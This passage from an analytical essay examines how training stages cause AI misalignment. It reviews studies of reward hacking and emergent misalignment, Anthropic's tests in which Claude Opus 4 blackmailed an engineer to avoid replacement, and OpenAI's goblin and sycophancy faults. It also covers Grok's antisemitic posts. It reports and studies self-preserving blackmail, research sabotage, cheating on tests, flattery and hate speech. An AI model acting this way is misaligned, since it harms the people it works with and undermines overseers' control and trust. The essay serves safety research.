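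Later training can also seem to undo the damage. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad answers in one subject and one type of task, such as medical advice, and then on good answers from various subjects and tasks. Most kinds of good answers brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of 240 prompts, whichever bad answers had caused it. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence about where misalignment originated, since good summaries of sports news might fix a problem caused by bad medical advice.

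The repair may also be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard questions, but their misalignment persisted in the weights and still appeared in answers to prompts that resembled the code.

### The same reward with a different instruction

When Claude learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, Anthropic's developers kept it from also developing a desire for world domination by changing the training prompt. They added a sentence that presented the cheating as acceptable. This affects what else the model learns from cheating, even if the scoring stays the same. Dubiński and colleagues discuss the method in connection with *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), a study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic.

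This makes it hard to attribute the broader misbehaviour to the reward alone. A reward for cheating can make a model cheat under either prompt, but whether the model also becomes hostile depends partly on the prompt. The faulty reward is still a cause, since without it the model would have had much less cheating to generalise from.

The method may leave some misalignment behind here too. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a model in the Anthropic study was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human preferences. Their own experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but in some versions the model trained on answers it wrote itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. These versions generally produced less misalignment in response to cues, though they still produced some.

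*Steering RL Training*, a comparison of methods for preventing reward hacking, found that instructions gave only modest protection against a model learning to cheat, and that the results varied a lot between runs. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because a prompt could fail to prevent cheating and still prevent it from spreading to other behaviour. Because runs varied so much, a single run with each prompt would be poor evidence of what the prompt does.

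### Training different models to cheat

Other researchers have kept the examples of cheating the same and changed the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on some of the exploits and tested them on the rest. GPT-OSS models used the new exploits much more readily than Qwen 3 models, which got significantly better at using them only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the Qwen models were also very slow to learn to cheat unless the researchers told them to look for ways to do it.

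Models from the same developer can differ as well. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training models on tasks where cheating does only minor harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it does serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%, and the increase was greater for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and had similar structures, so some of the cheating may have spread more easily than it would between real tasks.

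These comparisons show that the fine-tuning data doesn't determine the result, but the models differ in too many ways to identify what does.

### Separating the teacher from the text

In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next fragment of a text. The teacher often writes the text as well, so it is hard to tell whether a student inherits a fault from the text or from the teacher's probabilities. Askin and colleagues separated these two parts of training.

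The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B to give bad answers as a medical tutor and another to write bad summaries about sports. They used each copy both as a teacher and as a writer of training text, which gave four combinations of teacher and writer. The table shows how often the resulting students were misaligned, averaged over four kinds of question.

| | Text from the medical tutor | Text from the sports summariser |
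|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor as teacher | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summariser as teacher | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Switching the teacher changed the rate by 35 to 40 percentage points, while switching the writer changed it by less than 4. Students also copied their teacher's particular weaknesses. For example, students of the medical tutor did badly on medical tutoring even when the sports summariser had written their training text.

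The text made a large difference in another experiment, in which the researchers replaced a broad range of everyday requests with mathematics problems. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote its own answers, and the misaligned teacher only scored them. The student was misaligned in 6.7% of tests before this training, 67.2% after training on the everyday requests, and 24.5% after training on mathematics, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples. How much the text mattered therefore depended on what the researchers compared. The difference was small between two misaligned writers and large between everyday requests and mathematics. This is the problem Northcott raised about the choice of population.

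The experiment in which the misaligned teacher only scores the answers is also a better test of clean data than the one with GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers removed misaligned answers throughout training. They kept 80 to 85% of what a Qwen3-14B student wrote and trained it only on those answers, but it still became as misaligned as a student trained on all of its answers. Askin and colleagues cite a similar finding from production training, where filtering out episodes of reward hacking didn't remove the misalignment that followed.

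### Changing what the model learned earlier

Tan and colleagues ran a small test of whether earlier training changes the effect of later training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". In later training, prompts that relied on these associations could prevent the model from learning the corresponding habit. The same prompts didn't prevent this in a model that hadn't learned the associations first, so the same later training had different effects depending on what the model had already learned.

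Askin and colleagues tested whether the mix of pretraining data has this kind of influence. They built an artificial language and pretrained GPT-2-small on it from scratch.

The basic units of the language are "steps", which correspond to ideas. A step can appear as several different sequences of tokens, just as an idea can be worded in several ways. A domain is like a subject such as medicine, and it determines which steps appear and how one can follow another. A task determines which steps from the prompt belong in the answer.

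Every task has two consistent ways of answering. In one task, for example, the answer can be the last step of the prompt or the first. The researchers call one way aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful in itself. They then train the model in order:

1. Pretraining uses a chosen mixture of aligned and misaligned answers from every domain and task.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the aligned answers everywhere.
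3. More fine-tuning teaches the misaligned answers for one task in one domain.

Finally, they test the model on the other domains and measure how much its rate of misaligned answers has risen since the second step:

$$\Delta v_2 = v_2^{\text{after}} - v_2^{\text{aligned}}$$

Here *v*₂ is the share of misaligned answers. Subtracting the earlier rate matters because some pretraining mixtures might make the model give more misaligned answers even before the last step.

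The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. They compared the task the aligned model had learned best, which they call the easiest, with the one it had learned worst.

| Task used in the last step | Spread with 32.5% misaligned pretraining | Spread with 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | between 15 and 18% | between 15 and 18% |
| Hardest | about 7% | about 15% |

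Changing the pretraining mixture made a difference of at most 3 percentage points on the easiest task, but about 8 points on the hardest, where it also roughly doubled the spread. The effects of pretraining mixture and task therefore interact, whether we measure them as differences or as ratios. Similarly, the choice of task made a difference of at least 8 points with the smaller share of misaligned pretraining, but no more than about 3 points with the larger share.

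The extra misaligned pretraining mostly changed how far the misalignment spread beyond the domain trained on in the last step. The effect in other domains grew from 20% to 37% of the effect in the trained domain. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the effect in the trained domain rose only from about 35% to about 41%. If the extra pretraining had just made the last step more effective, the effect in other domains would have grown in proportion to the effect in the trained domain, and the ratio would have stayed at 20%.

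The researchers suggest that a model handles a well-learned task in much the same way in every domain, so a change in one domain affects the others. This would explain why misalignment spread widely from the easiest task with either mixture. In a separate experiment with six tasks, misalignment also spread further from the tasks the model had learned better. But the tasks differ in more than difficulty, and another difference between the easiest and hardest could explain the interaction.

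The experiment is good evidence that pretraining can change what later training does, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect in a commercial model. Choosing the first step instead of the last is very different from sabotaging safety research. The smallest share of misaligned answers was 32.5%, far more than most developers would expect to find in their data, and the comparison doesn't include a model with clean pretraining.

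Neither the reward nor the data alone determines how a model behaves, but changing either can make a large difference. The company could find that a new scoring rule stops its assistant from editing tests. That finding would be valid for its assistant, but the same rule might not work on one with a different pretraining corpus or different prompts.

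## Did pretraining cause Claude's blackmail in tests?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed people in tests. In May 2026 it concluded that the behaviour came largely from pretraining and that safety training had failed to remove it. This is the fullest public attempt to trace a serious misaligned behaviour to a stage of training, but Anthropic's experiments support some parts of the conclusion much better than others.

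### The blackmail test

Researchers at Anthropic placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's email. It learned from the messages that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic then tested sixteen models from several developers in similar scenarios. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

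The models understood what they were doing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) quotes an example of the reasoning that often preceded the threat. The model reasoned that it couldn't pursue its goal of serving American interests once the company shut it down. It acknowledged that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then argued that the stakes were high.

The test scenario clearly contributed to the blackmail. Anthropic's researchers said that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces usually offer other options. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic hasn't seen this behaviour in actual use, so the 96% figure isn't an estimate of how often it would happen outside tests.

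But the scenario can't be the whole explanation, because other models don't blackmail in it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version of the technical post by Kutasov and colleagues, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. Haiku 4.5 is weak evidence because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, but the company didn't do this with Opus 4.5 or later models.

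The high rates across five developers suggest a shared cause, and Anthropic's researchers took them as a sign that no single company's approach was to blame. All five models had learned from large amounts of human writing and faced the same scenario. They may also have had similar gaps in their safety training. Comparing their rates can't show which factor or factors led to the blackmail.

### Three possible explanations

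Kutasov and colleagues started with three explanations for Claude's behaviour:

- The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
- Something Claude learned in other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had a gap, so in this situation Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

Kutasov and colleagues now think the blackmail was largely due to a gap in Claude's safety training and to expectations it learned in pretraining. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats with a user, in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, the model had to act on its own. The researchers believe that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as its pretraining data had led it to expect an AI to behave.

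Under this explanation, the tendency came from the prior and persisted because of the gap in safety training. If the explanation is right, better safety training alone would have prevented the blackmail, as would a more benign prior alone.

Anthropic's public version reduces the list to two explanations. Either faulty rewards after pretraining encouraged the behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and later training didn't discourage it enough. Neither explanation clearly covers the possibility that correctly rewarded training on other tasks generalised badly, which Anthropic's experiments do the least to rule out.

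### The evidence for a prior and a gap

In a different test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had improved the character called Claude, and that the model behaves worse as it moves away from that character. This is good evidence that the safety training didn't fully generalise, but weaker evidence about pretraining, because the behaviour under other names could have come from any training that wasn't tied to the name Claude.

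The baseline in another experiment gives better evidence of where the tendency began. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on a small, generic set of chats, mainly to get it used to the chat format. It blackmailed in about 65% of runs without having gone through Anthropic's full safety and capability training, so a model evidently doesn't need that training to blackmail often. But the chats came from a production reinforcement learning run, so the model might have picked up some traits from whichever model wrote them.

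The researchers then changed the prior while keeping the chats the same. Before fine-tuning, they trained the base model on a large set of artificial documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Many imitated blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AI systems behaving well. The stories weren't designed around blackmail or the other tests. With this extra step, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

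To study the gap, they fine-tuned Sonnet 4 further. The table shows its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional fine-tuning | Amount of text | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
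| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the refusals alone had surprisingly little effect, given how closely the scenarios resembled the tests. To get examples with better reasoning, the researchers told the model to be transparent, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, then deleted these instructions before training on its answers. Both the reasoning and the choice in the answers seem to have mattered, as in Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's experiment with honest programs.

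In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. One user wants to give automatic systems more power to defend an electricity grid without human approval. Claude drafted an answer to each question, then rewrote it to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than the type of question.

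Another experiment tested more directly whether missing tools were part of the gap. The researchers took chats from the existing safety training, added descriptions of tools and varied the standing instructions. Although the tools were never useful for answering the user, the model improved somewhat faster on the three tests than it did with plain chats.

### What happened during reinforcement learning

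Kutasov and colleagues also prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model and trained them with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better aligned remained so, and the baseline improved too. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that neither the safety training nor the other training caused the problem, since alignment improved during reinforcement learning.

This is a reasonable argument against the idea that the safety training encouraged blackmail. Anthropic's public version describes a similar result, in which a scaled-down run of the usual safety-focused training reduced misalignment slightly and then stopped helping. If that training had rewarded the behaviour, the rate should have risen.

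The argument does much less to rule out bad generalisation from other training. The researchers used only reinforcement learning environments that targeted harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. If a model learned from thousands of difficult coding tasks to pursue its goal by any means, it would learn this in the environments they left out. The 65% baseline shows that such training isn't necessary for blackmail, but the training might still have raised the rate in Opus 4.

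### From a remedy to an origin

Much of the case for pretraining depends on inferring where the problem began from what fixed it. Training on pretraining-style documents reduced blackmail by more than two-thirds. But the same reasoning would also trace the problem to fine-tuning, because supervised fine-tuning on the advice examples reduced misalignment from 22% to about 1%.

Neither inference is sound, because many different changes may prevent the same behaviour. Askin and colleagues repaired the effects of bad medical advice with good answers on other subjects. In the same way, stories about admirable AI systems might reduce blackmail even in a model that had learned it from a faulty reward.

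Anthropic could test this by taking a base model that rarely blackmails, rewarding it for blackmail until it does so often, and then training it on the documents and stories. If its blackmail rate also fell by two-thirds, the fall in the original model's rate would be no evidence that the behaviour had come from pretraining.

The researchers also trained the model on the documents after ordinary pretraining, without changing the original corpus. To show that something in the corpus was necessary for the blackmail, they would have to remove it and train again.

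A remedy can even work in tests without affecting most of the underlying problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the tests. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

### How "a gap" became "the internet"

News reports gave a simpler explanation than the technical post. The headline in The Next Web attributed the blackmail to stories about evil AI, and so did Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic itself had given the same explanation on X, writing that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

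That sentence leaves out the gap in the safety training, which is half of the explanation that Kutasov and colleagues favour. It is also more specific about the other half, pretraining, than their evidence supports. Even if the tendency came from pretraining, it needn't have come from text about AI. People in novels, news reports and court records blackmail each other to keep their jobs. A model trained on such text could add blackmail to a story about an employee who has a compromising email and is about to be fired, even if it had never read about a hostile computer.

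Training on stories about good AI systems could counteract either of these sources, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious than the post on X, and say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. The Next Web also says the explanation is plausible but may be incomplete.

Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming humanity at large for Claude's behaviour. This criticism would have some force even if writing about dangerous AI did cause the blackmail, because Anthropic, rather than the people who wrote it, decided which text to train on and designed the safety training that had the gap.

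### Separating the prior from the gap

An experiment to separate the two causes would need at least four models. Two would be pretrained on an ordinary corpus, and two on a corpus in which other fiction replaced the stories about hostile AI. In each pair, one model's safety training would consist only of chats, while the other's would also include tasks where it used tools on its own.

If only the model with the ordinary corpus and chat-only training blackmailed people, both parts of Anthropic's explanation would be right, and the two causes would interact. If both models with chat-only training did so equally often, that training would matter but the stories about hostile AI wouldn't. If all four models did, the cause would have to be something else they shared.

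Anthropic's four Haiku-class models come close to this design, with artificial documents in place of a different corpus:

| | Generic fine-tuning | High-quality fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No extra documents | One model | None |
| Documents about the constitution | One model | Two models |

The missing combination would show whether the documents still matter once better fine-tuning has filled the gap. Without it, the comparison can't measure how the documents and the fine-tuning interact. The experiments on Sonnet 4 suggest that good fine-tuning can remove most misbehaviour on its own, since 3 million tokens of advice nearly eliminated it in a model whose pretraining hadn't changed. Later training could override whatever Sonnet 4 had learned from its corpus, at least in these tests.

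### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They used real web text, whereas Askin and colleagues had varied pretraining in an artificial language.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents that made up about 1% of the total. One of these models got documents in which AI systems in high-stakes situations chose to behave badly, and the other got documents in which they chose to behave well.

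The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote the artificial documents to match these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether the effect generalises. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

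| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

This is direct evidence that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. Good examples have a large effect that extends to the textbook questions, while the effect of bad examples is small and doesn't extend to them. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 51% isn't evidence of a preference for misbehaving.

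The filtered model is the closest thing to a test of Anthropic's claim about the internet, and it did choose misaligned actions less often. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show which kind of text was responsible. Tice and colleagues also suggest that this model may simply have learned little about an AI's possible reasons for misbehaving.

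### What survived later training

The researchers then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation. The good examples still reduced misalignment after this training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

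The harm from the bad examples did not last through later training. After both models received the same later training, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was *less* misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, from December 2025, reported the opposite. In that draft, the model trained on the bad examples was still more misaligned after later training, at 60% compared with 46%. The examples appeared only in midtraining, near the end of pretraining, whereas in the 2026 version they appeared throughout. The 2026 version also describes cases in which bad examples added late did lasting harm. The same kind of text may therefore help or hurt depending on when a model is trained on it, although the set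 of documents also changed between the two versions.

The draft contained another result that would have supported Anthropic's idea that a model falls back on its prior. After further training on unrelated questions and Python problems, the models seemed to return to the rates they had before safety training. The pattern didn't hold up when the researchers repeated this with about a hundred times as much data and a slightly different mixture, and they now say they were mostly "reading tea leaves" in the earlier result.

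Timing mattered less for the good examples. The researchers added them throughout pretraining for one model and only in the last 1% of base-model training for another. After post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%, although the first was trained on about ten times as many of the artificial documents. Developers can therefore repair an existing base model without starting again. But the second result doesn't imply that the misalignment arose in the last 1% of training, because a problem can be reduced at a different stage from the one that caused it.

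The experiment has important limits. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much chance affects the results. The models were too small for a realistic test with tools and email, and none went through reinforcement learning. A model that picks the worse of two written options wouldn't necessarily blackmail an engineer.

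*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a critical post from June 2026, accepts that good examples may work for moderately capable models but questions whether they will keep working. Its author worries that models that better understand their own situation could come to distrust developers who trained them on such material. The post describes this as speculation, and it disputes the remedy rather than the claim about where misalignment comes from.

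### A test with reinforcement learning and blackmail

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, fills some of these gaps. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

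On the questions Tice and colleagues wrote, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

Blackmail was a partial exception. In a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's scenario, the model trained on documents about aligned AI blackmailed less than the one trained on documents about misaligned AI. But both blackmailed less than the model trained on neither, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which text about misaligned AI teaches a model to blackmail. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind make alignment more prominent to the model. The documents may also have made the models better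 at recognising a test, which the experiment didn't control for.

Blackmail was also the only one of OpenAI's chat tests in which alignment didn't improve during reinforcement learning. This is a reason to measure Claude's blackmail rate before and after its training on coding and other practical tasks, a check that Anthropic's experiments left out. OpenAI's result doesn't show that training for capabilities encourages blackmail, and its model may differ from Claude in many ways.

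## What did developers find when they traced faults in released models?

Anthropic saw Claude's blackmail only in tests. Developers have also investigated faults that reached the public, where they could compare real conversations from before and after the trouble started. OpenAI blamed a training reward for a strange verbal habit and a combination of training changes for a bout of flattery. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok on the instructions given to the finished model.

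### Where the goblins came from

In the best-documented and least serious case, OpenAI's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. The habit was harmless, but the developers hadn't intended it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why it developed.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming. A larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as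 frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

These figures identify the prompt as a trigger, but they don't show whether it alone brought out the goblins or whether training had taught the model to respond to it this way. OpenAI suspected training, because mentions had increased from one model to the next. Its staff compared the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the two words and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

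This is good evidence that the reward favoured answers containing goblins, but it doesn't establish that the goblins caused the higher scores. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions, but it doesn't report doing so. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, removing goblins might only lead to another habit. OpenAI did find that the models also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too often.

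The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% with the prompt would be proportionally the same as a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour. That is probably right, but anything else in training that favoured creatures both with and without the prompt would have produced the same pattern. To rule this out, OpenAI would have had to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward.

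The last part of the explanation is that developers often use a model's answers from one round of training as examples in a later round of supervised fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them even if nobody rewards it for that, and its own answers may become examples in turn. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

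### Was the reward to blame?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality after release, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

The reward therefore explains where the increase originated, but it doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit. The examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could have preserved the habit without any further reward. The Nerdy reward might also have acted directly on GPT-5.5 during its own reinforcement learning, since OpenAI hadn't yet found the fault when training began. The published evidence doesn't distinguish between these two routes. To do that, OpenAI would need to compare versions of GPT-5.5 with and without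 the reward, each trained on filtered and unfiltered examples.

The case also makes it harder to blame a single stage. If the examples were the main route, a fault in one model's reinforcement learning caused a fault in another's supervised fine-tuning. An investigator who studied only GPT-5.5 would find the examples but not the reason they contained so many goblins. That reason was the reward, but someone who studied only the reward might wrongly expect the habit to disappear once the reward was gone.

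The reward also could not have worked without earlier training, because GPT must sometimes have mentioned goblins before anyone rewarded it for doing so. Without the reward, that tendency would have been unremarkable, and OpenAI had no reason to remove it.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI intervened at yet another stage by adding an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it, so users can bring the goblins back. This is possible only because the habit is still in the model's weights.

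### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a more complicated account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

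A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model's total reward is

$$R = w_p R_p + w_f R_f$$

where *R*ₚ is the primary reward, *R*_f is the reward from user feedback, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose also that the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering answer 2 points more. These numbers are invented. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. Now suppose that each of two changes lowers this weight by 0.1. After either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.1 points. After both, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

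In a case like this, engineers who tested each change separately would conclude that both were safe. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and it said that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

However, this isn't good evidence that the changes were harmless on their own, because none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Each change may have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone measuring it, and the effects may have added up. The company would need to train versions with one change each and measure their sycophancy to find out whether the changes interacted. OpenAI rightly called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". For instance, it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it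 broadly.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. But these tests partly measured how often people gave a thumbs-up. The new reward had trained the model on the same kind of approval, so flattering responses could score well in both training and testing. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

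The faulty reward signals made the model more sycophantic during training, but it reached the public because the tests were weak and the developer overruled its testers. With stronger tests, or if the developer had listened to its testers, the update might not have been released.

Withdrawing the update ended the worst of the flattery, which is strong evidence that something in the update had caused it. But the withdrawal reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. Some sycophancy also remained, since OpenAI went back to a March version that, according to The Decoder, had its own problems with sycophancy. The April update was therefore what Waters calls an actual difference maker between the two versions, but it wasn't the origin of GPT-4o's tendency to agree with people. That tendency could be much older, since Gupta and colleagues found that even some base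 models give in to a user's wrong suggestions.

Before the withdrawal, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it said was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former testing lead at OpenAI, doubted whether the episode was over. He asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them, and whether the restored version would pass them.

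### Grok's instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised that Friday. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's explanation, which traced the posts to a code update "upstream of the @grok bot" that it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that old code had made Grok susceptible to posts it read, including extremist ones.

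xAI gave more detail in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. As Willison (2025) quotes it, the company ran "multiple ablations", which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. These led it to three instructions. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that these lines caused Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a conversation.

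This kind of ablation is a better test than anything OpenAI reported for its two faults, because it changes only the instructions and keeps the weights fixed. But xAI didn't publish how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, so nobody else can judge how much each line contributed or whether the lines had to appear together to cause the misbehavior.

Other evidence also supports the view that the fault arose in deployment. People could still use Grok privately after xAI froze its public account, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Zvi noted in *No, Grok, No*, written the day after the posts, that by all reports this private version had not behaved the same way. If both versions had the same weights, the difference must have come from their instructions, the surrounding code or the posts they were reading.

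The New York Times later ran a more systematic test of Grok's politics. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different times. The prompts that xAI had introduced by July 11 moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. But on social topics such as abortion, Grok leaned left whatever the prompt. The test didn't cover the antisemitic posts, so it can't confirm xAI's diagnosis of those.

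### What the instructions leave unexplained

xAI's claim that the fault was "independent" of the model has two possible meanings. If it means that the company hadn't changed the model's weights, it may well be true. If it means that any model would have written the same posts under those instructions, the company's experiments don't support it, because they tested only Grok.

Zvi was very confident that adding one suspicious line to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had this result. He suspected that fine-tuning played a part. He was relying on experience rather than a test, and he wrote before xAI identified its three lines. Giving other companies' models the same instructions and conversations would test his claim. If those models declined to praise Hitler, the posts would have needed both the instructions and something about Grok's training, and xAI could have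 prevented them by changing either.

Musk gave an explanation that fits this account. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Excessive compliance sounds like something a model learns in training, although instructions can increase it. Musk later blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok.

It is also unclear which instructions were responsible. Around the July 4 weekend, xAI had separately changed the system prompt it publishes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new text told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and concludes that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed too. Before the worst posts became widely known, an outside programmer had told Fortune (2025) that a change to the system prompt explained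 Grok's shift to the right. xAI removed that instruction from the public prompt after the incident but restored it on July 15, so it presumably didn't consider the instruction dangerous by itself. The instruction may still have made the other three more harmful.

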